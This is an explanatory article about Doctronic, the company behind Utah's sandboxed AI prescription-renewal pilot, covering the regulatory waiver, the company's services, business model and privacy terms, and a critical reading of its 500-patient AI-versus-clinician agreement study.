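# Doctronic: the company behind Utah's AI prescription renewals

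## What is Doctronic, and why did Utah need to change the rules for it?

Doctronic is a New York health technology company that runs a free medical chatbot, its AI "doctor", and sells video visits with human physicians. Users describe a symptom or condition, and the chatbot tells them what might be going on. If that isn't enough, they can pay $39 for a video visit with a licensed physician in any of the 50 states. In July 2026 the company bought Summer Health, a text-based service for children's care (Pennic, 2026, *Doctronic Acquires Virtual Pediatric Platform Summer Health to Expand AI Primary Care*). For Utah residents, the AI also handles requests to renew prescriptions for medicines they already take, which is the service that made the company known.

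The Utah Department of Commerce announced that service on January 6, 2026, in a news release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The department called it the first state-approved program in the country to let an AI system "legally participate in medical decision-making for prescription renewals". Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy ("the Office") arranged the program and oversees it. National outlets, including Fortune (2026), covered the story within days. Renewing a prescription for a cholesterol tablet is routine, but the AI's role in the decision drew attention.

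Doctronic describes itself as "AI-native", which is a marketing term rather than a legal or technical category, but does reflect how the service runs. Users start with the AI chatbot and may never go further, though there are physicians behind it. In an ordinary clinic that adopts AI, patients still start with a clinician, and the software helps staff with existing work such as drafting visit notes or sorting messages. TechBuzz News (2026) likewise described Doctronic as a company built around autonomous AI. The term doesn't indicate how good the AI is. It also fits a little awkwardly in the state's news release, where the department wrote of an "AI-native health platform" and, a few lines later, of "keeping clinicians at the center of care".

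### How a prescription normally gets renewed

A physician might prescribe 90 blood pressure tablets, to be taken once a day, with three refills. The pharmacist can supply all four bottles without asking the physician again, because the original prescription covers them. The last three bottles are refills in the strict sense, meaning further supplies under an authorization still in force. After 360 days the prescription is used up, and the patient needs a renewal to keep taking the tablet. A renewal is a new authorization, so someone with the power to prescribe has to decide to give it.

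Most people, including most of those involved in the Utah program, use "renewal" and "refill" interchangeably. Doctronic used both in one sentence of its proposal to the state, which described "renewal requests" for a 30-, 60- or 90-day "refill". The proposal is part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which, despite its title, carries signatures from October 2025. The legal problem depends on the difference. If the AI only arranged refills, meaning further supplies under orders still in force, it would make no prescribing decision, and Utah would probably have had little to waive. The loose usage also makes the statistics unclear. In its news release, the Department of Commerce put renewals at roughly 80% of "all medication activity", without giving a source or explaining whether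 that figure includes ordinary refills.

A renewal often starts when a patient asks for more tablets and the pharmacist finds that the prescription has expired. The pharmacist then has to contact the prescriber's office, where someone approves the request, turns it down, or asks the patient to come in first. Doctronic told the state that clinicians often renew without any contact with the patient, or after a standard set of questions. The company has an interest in making the job look routine, but the Office gave much the same account in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of May 6. The Office wrote that primary care requests frequently go into a queue, where a covering clinician, who may not be the patient's own, approves them with limited review of recent test results. It conceded that precise national data on how closely clinicians review each request are limited, so there is no good estimate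 of how often this happens.

Some professionals other than physicians may also authorize a renewal. According to Doctronic's proposal, Utah has in recent years extended prescribing authority to nurse practitioners, physician assistants, psychologists and pharmacists. But a pharmacist filling someone else's prescription acts on that prescriber's authority. The Utah Code (2019) defined "dispense" as interpreting, evaluating and carrying out a drug order "under a lawful order of a practitioner". The pharmacist still exercises judgment and can question an order that looks wrong.

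Most states make an exception that lets a pharmacist supply an emergency refill when the prescriber can't be reached. In Utah, the patient must be currently using the medicine, the prescription must be on file at that pharmacy, and the drug must not be a controlled substance (one restricted by law because of its potential for abuse, such as an opioid). The pharmacist may supply either 30 days' worth or the quantity last dispensed. The Office has emphasized this exception as a precedent because, in its view, it shows that Utah already accepts decisions to continue a medicine based on pharmacy records alone.

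The emergency rule is a limited precedent, because it covers a gap in supply and a licensed pharmacist applies it. The Office acknowledged that the comparison is "not a complete defense" of Doctronic's model, since a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and may remember what the patient has been taking.

### Why an AI could not lawfully do the same

State laws determine who may be licensed to practice medicine and what each licensed profession may do. Zach Boyd, the Office's director, pointed to these scope-of-practice laws when he explained the pilot to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). *Unlawful and unprofessional conduct* (2026), a section of Utah's state code, makes it unlawful to practice a licensed profession without a license. One of the state's drug provisions, in the Utah Code (2012), defined a practitioner as "an individual" whom the state has licensed or otherwise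 authorized to prescribe.

Without a change to Utah's rules, a renewal issued by software alone would not be a practitioner's lawful order, because software is not an individual and holds no license. A pharmacist would therefore have no proper basis for filling it, and whoever ran the software would risk a charge of unlicensed practice.

Doctronic faced two further obstacles, both addressed in the list of rules that the state agreed not to enforce. The first was Utah's telehealth law, which was written with human providers in mind. It requires anyone who treats patients remotely to document, among other things, the patient's relevant history and current symptoms. The second was that Doctronic's own physicians could face discipline for unprofessional conduct if they put their names on renewals while relying on an AI and without dealing with the patient. The agreement protects them from action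 by the licensing authority for doing this, which suggests that both sides thought the risk was real.

People disagree about how large a step this was. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that the state had in effect given a medical license to something that is not human (ABC News ran the story as *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). The Office rejects that description in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, maintaining that no agreement licenses an AI company to practice a regulated profession and that a licensed physician's name is on every renewal.

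Whether the Office or Bressman is right depends on the stage of the pilot. In Phase 1, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, so the Office's description fits well enough, because the AI prepares a decision and a licensed person makes it. In Phase 2, the AI may send a renewal straight to the pharmacist, who can fill it without any physician having looked at that patient's request. The physician approves it only in the sense of having set the protocol beforehand. Bressman's description seems more accurate for this phase, regardless of whose name is on the order.

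### What Utah's regulatory sandbox allows

Utah used a regulatory sandbox rather than rewriting its prescribing laws. In a sandbox, a state relaxes chosen rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product under supervision. Deseret News quoted Boyd describing this as a power to "temporarily relax laws" and let businesses experiment in ways the state is comfortable with. The reasoning is that legislators wrote most rules before the technology existed, so a rule may block a useful product for reasons unrelated to the harm it was meant to prevent. A supervised trial is supposed to produce evidence on whether the rule should change.

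The power comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) in the Utah Code, which also created the Office. The Office opened in July 2024, according to GovTech. Its main tool is the regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract that lets one company use an AI product despite a law or rule that might impede it. The agreement can reduce fines, give the company time to fix a violation before penalties apply, or set terms tailored to the product. Under Doctronic's tailored terms, the state's Division of Professional Licensing, which enforces the licensing rules, agreed not to pursue the company for letting its AI authorize renewals, as long as the company keeps to the agreement.

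The Office cannot grant this alone, because the head of the agency that enforces the rule must also sign. For Doctronic, that was the director of the licensing division. An applicant must show that it has the expertise and money to run the test, that the product offers consumers substantial benefits that may outweigh the risks, and that it has a plan for monitoring those risks. The test must also be suitably limited in scale. Under the Office's *Regulatory Relief Process*, the company also supplies a working demonstration before anyone signs, so that the Office can "red-team" it, or deliberately attack it to find faults.

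Each agreement must set out the limits on use, the safeguards, what the company must disclose to consumers, and what it must report. The Office must audit the company while the agreement is in force and may end the agreement at any time, for any reason. The Act expressly provides that signing an agreement is not an endorsement by the state.

A first agreement can last at most 12 months. The Act, as amended in 2026, lets the Office add up to two extensions of 12 months each. That fits Boyd's description of a custom regulatory environment lasting one to three years, which he gave in an interview for Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Doctronic's contract, which predates the amendment, allows one extension. The company approached the state, and its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that one attraction was that Utah had the "most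 mature AI sandbox".

The relief also covers only one company, and only 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of medicines that a licensed provider has already prescribed. The Office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page rules out new prescriptions and changes to a treatment plan. Doctronic's chatbot and video visits remain under the ordinary rules. The Associated Press noted that both federal and state laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals. An agreement with the Office can set aside only Utah's law.

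### Timeline

- **September 2023:** Doctronic begins serving users, by its own account to the state.
- **2025:** The company raises its seed and Series A rounds, the early rounds of money from outside investors.
- **October 23–24, 2025:** The Office, the licensing division and Doctronic sign the agreement, which starts the 12-month term.
- **December 2025:** The renewal service goes live in Utah, according to Deseret News.
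- **January 6, 2026:** The Department of Commerce announces the program.
- **March 2026:** Doctronic raises its Series B round.
- **April 20, 2026:** The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) protests to the state in a letter.
- **About August 2026:** The pilot is still in Phase 1. "Right now it's still humans in the loop," co-founder Matt Pavelle tells Fierce Healthcare.
- **October 2026:** The original 12 months run out. Doctronic may ask for an extension, but the Office explains in its list of frequently asked questions that the pilot does not renew automatically: the Office has to decide on any continuation past that month.

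## Who founded Doctronic, and what does it sell?

Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz founded Doctronic and run it as co-chief executives. Pavelle came from consumer internet companies, and Oskowitz is a surgeon.

Doctronic is Pavelle's twelfth startup, according to Business Insider (2025), in *Check out the exclusive 11-slide pitch deck*. His earlier ones included businesses in renters' rewards, wine and luxury fashion, and about two-thirds of his companies have sold directly to consumers. He has a computer science degree from Carnegie Mellon and has started or run companies since 2000. *Matt Pavelle*, his profile on the organization-chart site The Org, lists one "unicorn" (a private company worth at least $1 billion), two exits and two turnarounds, but doesn't identify which companies these were.

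Oskowitz is a vascular surgeon who operates on diseased arteries and veins at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). He also studies stem cell treatments there for aortic aneurysms, which are bulges in the body's main artery. He earned his medical degree and doctorate at Tulane and trained in surgery at UCLA, according to UCSF's *Adam Oskowitz, MD, PhD*. That page lists him as a staff physician, while an older UCSF page, *Adam Oskowitz*, listed him as an associate professor of surgery.

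His specialty is not closely related to the coughs, rashes and blood pressure checks that Doctronic mostly handles. The company has since hired a separate chief medical officer, Byron Crowe, who is also on the faculty of Stanford's department of medicine (his biography is in doc.health's *Byron Crowe*).

### Where the idea came from

Pavelle traces the company to the calls his wife, a doctor, got from friends with medical questions. He says these friends worked at Meta, Apple, Google or Microsoft and had excellent insurance, but couldn't get answers from their own doctors quickly enough. The calls continued for about a decade before the release of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model in 2022 gave him a way to address the problem. He told the story on a business podcast, and Frontlines.io's *Doctronic* (2026) retells it.

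This is his account alone. On a 2025 version of its *About* page, Doctronic instead said the idea came from Pavelle's own frustrating experience of delayed diagnoses and long waits. Both versions could be true, but the story about the friends is also a good sales argument because it suggests that even people with the best insurance need the product.

Sources also disagree about when the company began. Business Insider and Frontlines.io both date the launch to September 2023, but the *Doctronic* profile from Lightspeed Venture Partners, one of the investors, gives 2024 as the founding year. In March 2024 "Doctronic" was still only a trade name of Uplift Cardio Inc., a Delaware company, so the earlier date may refer to the service and the later one to a company of that name.

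The first version had no user accounts, and a conversation disappeared when the user closed it. Pavelle advertised it in Facebook groups for people with chronic conditions, and he thinks that about half of them immediately banned it for commercial activity. Members of the other groups started using it and within days were asking for a way to save their chats.

In its *Terms of Service* of March 2024, the company warned that "Doctronic is frequently incorrect" and barred anyone without a primary care physician from using the service. It now advertises "the world's #1 AI doctor".

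### The free consultation

A new user gives their age and sex and describes the problem, but doesn't have to give a name. The AI asks follow-up questions, much as a nurse does before an appointment. According to *Doctronic Secures $20M to Scale Personalized AI Doctor* (Sohail, 2025), the AI then returns four possible explanations with an estimate of how likely each one is, a plan of next steps, and a note to show a clinician.

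The note follows a format that clinicians call SOAP, for subjective, objective, assessment and plan. For a sore throat, the patient's description of the pain would go under "subjective" and the likely cause under "assessment". The "objective" section is for measurements and examination findings, so it may contain little when nobody has examined the patient. Users who want to keep the note have to download it or open an account before closing the browser.

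Doctronic gives users rather different descriptions of this consultation. Its list of frequently asked questions, the *Resource Center*, promises "possible diagnoses with probabilities and likely treatment plans". The current *Terms of Service* state that the AI is not a physician, that its output is not intended as diagnosis or medical advice, and that users must promptly review it with a clinician. The terms also forbid using the AI for emergencies or to manage cancer, neurological disorders or autoimmune diseases. In Illinois and Nevada, the AI doesn't respond to mental health concerns because of state rules on AI in behavioral health.

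Some of these differences look like ordinary legal caution, but others are contradictions. For example, in its FAQ the company invites people abroad to use the chatbot, but its terms require every user to live in the United States or its territories.

### Video visits and the medical practice

After the AI consultation, a user can press a button to see a doctor. Doctronic added these visits in December 2024, and they cost $39, or the patient's usual copay with insurance. Users can't skip the AI chat, because the company uses it to prepare the case for the physician. Doctronic reports an average wait of about five minutes but promises only "under 30 minutes" on its home page.

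The physicians can diagnose conditions, write prescriptions, order lab tests and provide sick notes. They don't prescribe controlled substances or ADHD medicines. The $39 covers only the consultation, so patients buy any medicine separately at a pharmacy. Dissatisfied patients can get a refund if they paid directly, or get their next visit free if they used insurance.

Doctronic says on its home page that it accepts all insurance plans, but according to its terms, the practice may be out of network and patients owe whatever their plan doesn't pay. Someone who uses insurance without checking first could pay more than $39. On a page aimed at people aged 65 and over, Doctronic also advertises that it accepts Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for that age group.

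Legally, patients receive care from Doctronic Physicians Group, a set of affiliated professional companies that engage the doctors, and not from the technology company. Telehealth businesses often use this structure because many states restrict the practice of medicine by ordinary corporations. A video visit therefore creates a doctor-patient relationship with a physician who is responsible for the care, while a chat with the AI does not.

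In March 2026 the practice employed 50 doctors covering primary care, urgent care, women's health and mental health. That figure comes from an interview with Oskowitz on the technology talk show TBPN, which TBPN Digest summarized by machine in *Doctronic raises $40M Series B for AI-native care platform* (2026). Patients anywhere in the country can use the practice, but a physician needs a license for the state where the patient is, so fewer than 50 doctors may be available in any one state.

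Doctronic added care for children by buying Summer Health. Summer Health's founder, Ellen DaSilva, said the service would switch to AI triage, with a pediatrician available when needed (Fierce Healthcare, *AI doctor startup Doctronic acquires Summer Health to move into pediatric care*). Doctronic now offers care from birth, with a parent using the service on the child's behalf.

Doctronic's terms already list Summer Health's medical group among the affiliated practices, but they still forbid users to give the company personal information about anyone under 18 "for any reason". A parent who asked about a child's fever would seem to break that rule.

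### Collecting a patient's records

Doctronic can also gather a user's medical records from different hospitals and clinics. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, lists it as a patient-facing app. According to CMS's *Doctronic* page, last modified in July 2026, users don't have to log in to each provider's website or call each office. The AI checks the collected records for things that need attention, such as an overdue vaccine or a detail that one doctor recorded and another never saw.

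The records come through TEFCA, a nationwide framework for exchanging health information. Patients can request their own files, and a Doctronic physician can retrieve them for treatment once a patient books a visit. If the networks return nothing, the company says it will contact the provider directly. Users can then ask the AI about their records, and the physician can read them before a visit. Users can't use this feature anonymously, because the request has to identify whose records to send.

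This could fix a weakness of the anonymous chat, where the AI has only the information the user thinks to provide. But the government listings don't show how well it works. The developer supplied the description in Medicare.gov's *Doctronic* listing, as Medicare notes there, and neither page says how often the search finds a complete record.

### What it offers insurers and health systems

In April 2025 Pavelle told Business Insider that Doctronic might eventually work with employers but was staying "firmly consumer-first". By October, in an interview for AlleyWatch's *Doctronic Raises $20M to Make Primary Care Instantly Accessible*, he listed employers, health plans and health systems among the company's sources of revenue.

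The company offers these organizations its AI as a first point of contact for their members or patients. A benefits administrator can put the chatbot inside its own app, under its own brand. The chatbot then directs people to a suitable next step, which Doctronic pitches as a way to reduce unnecessary trips to urgent care or the emergency room. Doctronic says some employers already provide unlimited AI and physician visits as a staff benefit. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that such clients generally want a specific return on their AI spending.

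He didn't name any of them, and few partners are public. Sohail reported in September 2025 that an "upcoming" collaboration with Safe Harbor Health would bring Doctronic's AI into a wellness program serving more than 100,000 patients. That number is the size of the program, so it doesn't indicate how many people have used Doctronic through it.

The evidence is firmer for Simple HealthKit, which sells at-home screening tests, because its chief executive, Sheena Menezes, discussed the partnership in Fierce Healthcare's *Doctronic, Simple HealthKit partner to connect at-home screening with AI-powered clinical care*. People with abnormal results are sent to Doctronic for AI guidance and a consultation with a clinician (HLTH, 2026). This arrangement brings Doctronic patients, which is different from an insurer or hospital paying to use its AI.

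In *Let’s Shape the Future of Healthcare*, Doctronic also advertises that an unnamed clinic screened over 5,000 patients for autoimmune flare-ups with more than 90% "triage accuracy". Outsiders can't check this without the clinic's name or a definition of accuracy. The example is also odd, because the company's own terms tell consumers not to manage autoimmune diseases with the AI.

### How a free service makes money

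Doctronic offers the consultation for free to attract patients and earns money when some pay for a visit. Pavelle told Business Insider that most users arrived through ordinary web searches, often while looking up a symptom, so the company didn't have to buy an ad for each one. Its other main source of income is contracts with organizations. It currently earns nothing from Utah renewals because it has waived the planned $4 fee.

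Doctronic has a financial interest in what users do after the chat, because the AI suggests a next step beside a button for buying one. Oskowitz argues that most of the demand is new rather than taken from other doctors, and that people bring the AI questions they would never ask a doctor, such as what to eat for high cholesterol.

Doctronic can sustain low prices only if each visit takes little of a physician's time. Oskowitz said in the TBPN interview that the AI makes Doctronic's physicians roughly ten times as efficient as those in traditional telehealth. The reasoning is that the AI has already taken the history and drafted the note, so the physician can begin with the decision.

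The numbers he gave don't amount to a tenfold gain. He said Doctronic's physicians could see 15 or more patients an hour instead of four, and 15 is slightly less than a fourfold gain. A tenfold gain would mean 40 patients an hour, or 90 seconds each. Even 15 an hour leaves four minutes per patient, including any time spent reading the AI's summary and writing a prescription.

Oskowitz offered no timing data or comparison group with the claim, and it isn't clear whether 15 patients an hour is an average or a fast doctor's best rate. The number of visits doesn't settle it either. In July 2026 he said there were "tens of thousands" a month. If that meant 20,000, shared among 50 doctors, each would see 400 patients a month, which would take 100 hours at the ordinary rate of four an hour. At 60,000 visits, the ordinary rate would require 300 hours each, or about 70 a week, which is unlikely. The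 claim could be partly right, but checking it would require knowing how many hours the doctors actually worked and whether faster visits were as good.

The figure matters to the company because visit fees have to pay the physician and cover the cost of all the free chats. At $39 a visit, four patients an hour bring in $156, and fifteen bring in $585. Pavelle told AlleyWatch that this kind of efficiency makes each visit profitable and pays for the free service, but he gave no costs or margins. Union Square Ventures, another investor, has written that Doctronic delivers care at a tenth of the traditional cost, also without showing how it got that number.

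### Privacy promises and the privacy policy

Doctronic promises in its FAQ that it never trains AI on users' data and never sells or shares it. Its current *Privacy Policy* gives the company considerably more freedom with that data.

The company reserves the right to remove identifying details from what users type and what the AI answers, then use the result for any purpose, including training AI models. The promise in the FAQ holds only if a chat stops being "your data" once those details are gone, and most users would probably not read it that way. The summary at the top of Doctronic's *Terms of Service* still included the line "We don't train our AI on your conversation" in June 2026, but the company had removed it by November.

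None of this proves that Doctronic has trained a model on its adult users' chats, but the company does value the data. Union Square Ventures wrote that every interaction adds to a proprietary dataset, and company executives told Fierce Healthcare that Summer Health's more than 100,000 text conversations would help them develop AI for children.

Doctronic says it does not sell personal information "in the traditional sense", but it passes data from cookies and similar tracking tools to advertising partners, which it concedes the law may count as selling or sharing. This data includes the user's device type, internet address, approximate location and interactions with the site. The policy doesn't list the text of chats among this data. However, visiting an AI doctor's website can itself suggest a health concern, and the site collects an internet address even from users who never give a name.

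Doctronic's separate *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy* covers health information protected by laws in Washington, Nevada and similar states. It lists marketing vendors and outside researchers among the recipients of this information, which can include diagnoses and reproductive health details. The policy limits disclosure to what is reasonably necessary to provide the service, unless the user consents to more.

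The company also calls its service "HIPAA-aligned", referring to the federal health privacy law. HIPAA binds "covered entities", mainly insurers and healthcare providers that bill electronically, as well as contractors that handle patient data for them. Under the privacy policy, the physician group is a covered entity when it bills insurers. Someone who only chats with the AI is dealing with the technology company, under the company's own policy, so HIPAA may not apply. In the Medicare listing, the company describes Doctronic as a covered entity without distinguishing the chatbot from the practice.

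Medical records that the physician group obtains have stronger protection, because HIPAA governs them and the group promises not to sell health information. Users of the Utah renewal service get the strictest terms. Doctronic promises not to sell, use or disclose their information for advertising, marketing or any other commercial purpose, even with identifying details removed, and it excludes that information from AI training.

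## How does Doctronic's AI reach a diagnosis, and how accurate is it?

Doctronic's AI interviews the patient by text, passes the answers among many specialized AI programs, and writes a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. The company has published only an outline of this process. Its evidence that the AI is accurate comes mainly from one study of 500 patients, in which the AI and a clinician gave the same main diagnosis in 81% of cases and compatible treatment plans in 99.2%. These figures measure agreement with clinicians who had already received the AI's note, so they don't show how often the AI is right.

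### From the chat to the written note

*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public description of Doctronic's system. It describes more than 100 "agents" that divide up the work of a primary care office. Each agent is a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) with one job and instructions for doing it. The paper doesn't list the jobs. One model can fill many roles if it gets separate instructions for each, so the system may use fewer than 100 models.

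The agents pass information to one another during the chat, which lasted a median of 8.4 minutes in the study. The system then writes the SOAP note that the user receives.

One of the study's examples is a 66-year-old woman with a week-long sore throat and a thick white coating in her throat. The AI listed oral thrush, a fungal infection, first, followed by strep throat and two less common conditions. It suggested a throat swab, and a blood sugar test because diabetes makes thrush more likely. It named one drug for thrush and another for strep. Much of the plan was therefore conditional, which matters for the study's results.

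### What "collective intelligence" means

Doctronic and its investors say the agents also argue about the case before the system settles on an answer. They call this "collective intelligence", a phrase that also appears in other descriptions of the company, such as Torys' *Doctronic raises US$40 million in Series B financing* (2026). According to Business Insider, AI "specialists" in different areas of medicine debate their findings. Depending on the question, the system may use a model from OpenAI, one from Anthropic, or several at once and take the consensus. Doctronic writes in *Smarter Healthcare Starts Here* that the agents "challenge each other's conclusions" before making a recommendation.

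Combining several models' answers can improve accuracy. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, at least two of them will be right about 90% of the time, so a majority vote beats any one model. But the gain disappears if the models all make the same mistakes. Doctronic's agents could do this, because AI models are trained on much of the same text and all of the agents depend on what one patient typed. If the patient forgets to mention a medicine, the agents can't find that out by debating.

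Doctronic hasn't published how the debate works, including which agents take part, whether they vote, and what happens when they can't agree. Hayat and colleagues described agents that cooperate and share data but didn't mention a debate, so their study can't show whether debating improves the diagnoses. Testing that would require running the same models on the same cases without the debate.

Pavelle told Frontlines.io that GPT-3.5 was "wildly inaccurate" on medical questions when he and Oskowitz began, so they had their doctors write medical guidelines for it. The system uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a library for passages relevant to the case and adds them to the model's instructions. The model can then work from the guideline instead of relying on its training. Pavelle told AlleyWatch in October 2025 that there were thousands of these guidelines, while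 Frontlines.io reported tens of thousands a few months later.

This account makes Doctronic's marketing claim of "an AI trained on peer-reviewed medicine, not social media threads" look doubtful. If the system runs on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, those models learned from a very broad range of text, including a lot of the internet. They would use the curated medical material mostly as a reference while answering. That can still improve the answers, but it is different from training an AI only on medical research.

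More importantly, Hayat and colleagues didn't name the underlying models or their versions, or publish the agents' instructions or the guidelines. Without these details, outside researchers can't rebuild the system to test it, or tell how closely the current version resembles the one the study's patients used in March 2025. Newer models may well have improved the system, but the study's figures are for the older version.

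### How the study worked

Hayat and colleagues analyzed 500 consecutive urgent care visits from the first week of March 2025. Each patient chatted with the AI and then had a video visit with one of the practice's clinicians, who included physicians and advanced practice providers (nurse practitioners or physician assistants). The researchers compared the AI's note with the clinician's.

The patients were 18 to 88 years old, with a median age of 39, and 57% were women. Sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis were the most common problems. About half the patients (53%) had at least two chronic conditions, but only 3% of cases scored as highly complex. The authors left out visits with incomplete transcripts or missing notes and did not report how many.

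All 500 patients in the study had gone on from the free chat to a video visit, which most users of a free chatbot probably don't do. This matters for safety because the study would miss anyone with a serious illness who left without a visit after the AI wrongly reassured them.

The researchers had an OpenAI model, which they call GPT-4.0, do most of the judging. They gave it each pair of notes and asked whether the main diagnoses matched, whether any of Doctronic's top four diagnoses matched the clinician's, and whether the treatment plans were compatible. Human judges checked randomly selected pairs while the researchers were developing these questions. Afterwards, one board-certified physician reviewed the cases in which the model had found different main diagnoses.

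| What the study compared | Result | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| Same main diagnosis | 405 of 500 (81%) | AI model |
| A match among the AI's top four diagnoses | 477 of 500 (95.4%) | AI model |
| Compatible treatment plans | 496 of 500 (99.2%) | AI model |
| Main diagnoses differed: AI's note better | 35 of 97 (36.1%) | One physician |
| Main diagnoses differed: clinician's note better | 9 of 97 (9.3%) | One physician |
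| Same diagnosis after all, in different words | 36 of 97 (37.1%) | One physician |
| Not possible to say which was better | 17 of 97 (17.5%) | One physician |

The paper's totals are off by two. If 405 of 500 pairs matched, 95 should have been left for the physician, not 97. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, which is too small to change the overall result.

### How precise the numbers are

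With 500 cases, chance alone gives the 81% agreement rate a 95% margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.81 × 0.19 ÷ 500)). The true rate for similar patients is therefore probably between 78% and 84%. Hayat and colleagues reported a nearly identical range.

They also found no "hallucinations", which they defined as a diagnosis or treatment plan that the chat transcript didn't support. Finding none in 500 cases is compatible with any rate up to about 0.6%, or one consultation in 170. At that rate, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none (0.994^500 ≈ 0.05). The authors calculated an upper limit of 0.7%.

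Even this calculation assumes that the check would have caught every hallucination, and it's not clear how the check worked. The paper includes the four sets of instructions given to the AI judge, and none of them mentions hallucinations. The definition of a hallucination was also narrow. In one published example, the AI wrote under "objective" that the patient "appears in general good health", although it had only exchanged text messages with her. A broader definition might have counted that as a hallucination.

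### Why treatments can match when diagnoses don't

The AI and the clinician had different main diagnoses in 95 cases but incompatible treatment plans in only four. Some of this gap arises because different diagnoses can lead to similar care. In one case, the clinician diagnosed a viral infection and the AI diagnosed viral pharyngitis, a sore throat caused by a virus, and the care is much the same for both. When a diagnosis is uncertain, two clinicians may also favor different explanations but order the same test first. Hayat and colleagues argued that it is better to compare plans than diagnoses because the plan determines what happens to the patient.

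That isn't always true. In one kind of case, the reviewing physician couldn't decide between contact dermatitis and mild cellulitis. Contact dermatitis is a skin reaction usually treated by avoiding the irritant and perhaps using a steroid cream, while cellulitis is a bacterial infection that calls for antibiotics.

The scoring rules probably explain much of the rest. The AI judge had to count two plans as consistent if one contained all the key elements of the other, even if it added more, or if one was a single phrase and the other a longer plan with a similar approach. It also had to accept plans that differed only because one called for a test first. Doctronic's AI usually wrote long plans with conditional treatments for several possible illnesses, while the clinicians often wrote short ones, so the AI's plan had a good chance of including whatever the clinician chose.

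In one example, a 41-year-old woman had a sore throat, upset stomach and headache. The AI listed a viral infection first and strep throat third, and suggested amoxicillin if a test confirmed strep. The clinician learned that her daughter had just been diagnosed with strep, which was not in the AI's note, and decided to treat the woman for it. The AI judge scored the treatment plans as a match, even though the AI's plan called for testing first and the clinician had decided to treat.

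The rules for matching diagnoses were generous too. They allowed a symptom to match a disease that might be causing it, so "leg swelling" could match "deep vein thrombosis", a potentially dangerous blood clot. But the judge also missed some real matches. When the physician reviewed the mismatches, he or she found 36 pairs in which the two diagnoses were the same. Counting those would raise agreement from 81% to about 88%. Nobody systematically reviewed the 405 matches for pairs that should have failed, so this check could only raise the figure.

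The same AI judge also rated the similarity of each pair of notes from 0 to 10, and the average was 6.1. Under its instructions, a 6 meant moderate differences in emphasis, phrasing or the symptoms included. So 99.2% is the share of plans that met a fairly lenient standard, and doesn't mean that the AI and the clinicians wrote nearly identical plans.

### The clinicians had the AI's answer first

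The study's most serious problem is that clinicians received the AI's note before seeing the patient. They didn't have to use it, but people who have seen a plausible answer tend to stay close to it, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. Hayat and colleagues acknowledged this and recommended testing clinicians who haven't seen the note.

The published examples suggest that some clinicians drew on the AI's plan when writing their own. For the woman with the coated throat, the clinician prescribed nystatin, an antifungal liquid, with the same instructions as the AI, "4-6 mL swished and swallowed four times daily". That is an ordinary dose, so the clinician might have chosen it anyway, but the phrasing looks copied. For the woman whose daughter had strep, the clinician's plan consisted only of having "reviewed plan of care from intake with patient" and given follow-up instructions. "Intake"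 seems to mean the AI's interview and note, in which case the study partly compared the AI's plan with itself.

The paper reports that the two sets of notes shared less than 9% of their vocabulary in a typical pair. This doesn't show that the clinicians worked independently. Several of them wrote "see intake" in place of the patient's history, and a note that refers to another note will share few words with it.

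The clinicians also had an advantage, because they could see the patients and ask more questions. This would tend to lower agreement, since they might learn something that changed the diagnosis. It's impossible to tell from the data how far this effect offset the anchoring.

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined a virtual clinic at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital system, that used AI from K Health, a rival of Doctronic. The study had a similar weakness, since physicians could see the AI's recommendations, but it judged quality better by having experts rate the recommendations. According to Hayat and colleagues' summary, the AI and the physicians agreed in only 56.8% of 461 visits, and experts rated the AI's recommendations as optimal more often than the physicians' (77.1% against 67.1%).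 The two studies defined agreement differently, so their figures aren't evidence that Doctronic's AI is better than K Health's. The K Health results do show that an AI can make good recommendations despite low agreement with physicians, and by the same logic, high agreement doesn't guarantee good recommendations.

### Who was right when they disagreed

Investors have emphasized the physician's review. Lightspeed's *Investing in Doctronic* (2025) states that when the AI and clinicians disagreed, the AI was superior four times more often. The ratio is about right, at 35 cases to 9, but it is based on one physician's judgment of 44 cases out of 500.

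The reviewing physician also knew which notes came from the AI. Hayat and colleagues wrote that hiding this was impractical because the AI's notes were so uniform that the reviewer would recognize them within a few pairs. The physician compared notes rather than watching the visits, so a thorough AI note may look better than a hurried human one even if the clinician handled the patient well.

In one case, a 42-year-old woman had sharp pain in her left side a week after finishing antibiotics for a urinary tract infection. The AI suspected kidney stones or a kidney infection and suggested urine and blood tests and a scan. The clinician wrote down "flank pain", recommended ibuprofen, and told her to watch for fever, blood or a return of the infection. The reviewer preferred the AI's note. But the authors didn't follow up with any patients, so they couldn't tell whether she needed the scan.

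Without outcome data, the study can't identify cases where the AI and the clinician agreed but were both wrong, and it would count those cases as successes. Hayat and colleagues acknowledge this in their limitations, writing that the findings "show agreement, not accuracy". They are less careful in their conclusion, which states that the AI can "autonomously and safely assess" urgent care patients.

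### How the company presents the study

All eight authors own shares in Doctronic, and two of them are its founders, so nobody independent designed the test or chose the cases. Companies often study their own products, and Doctronic disclosed the shareholdings and published its scoring instructions, which lets outsiders find the problems above.

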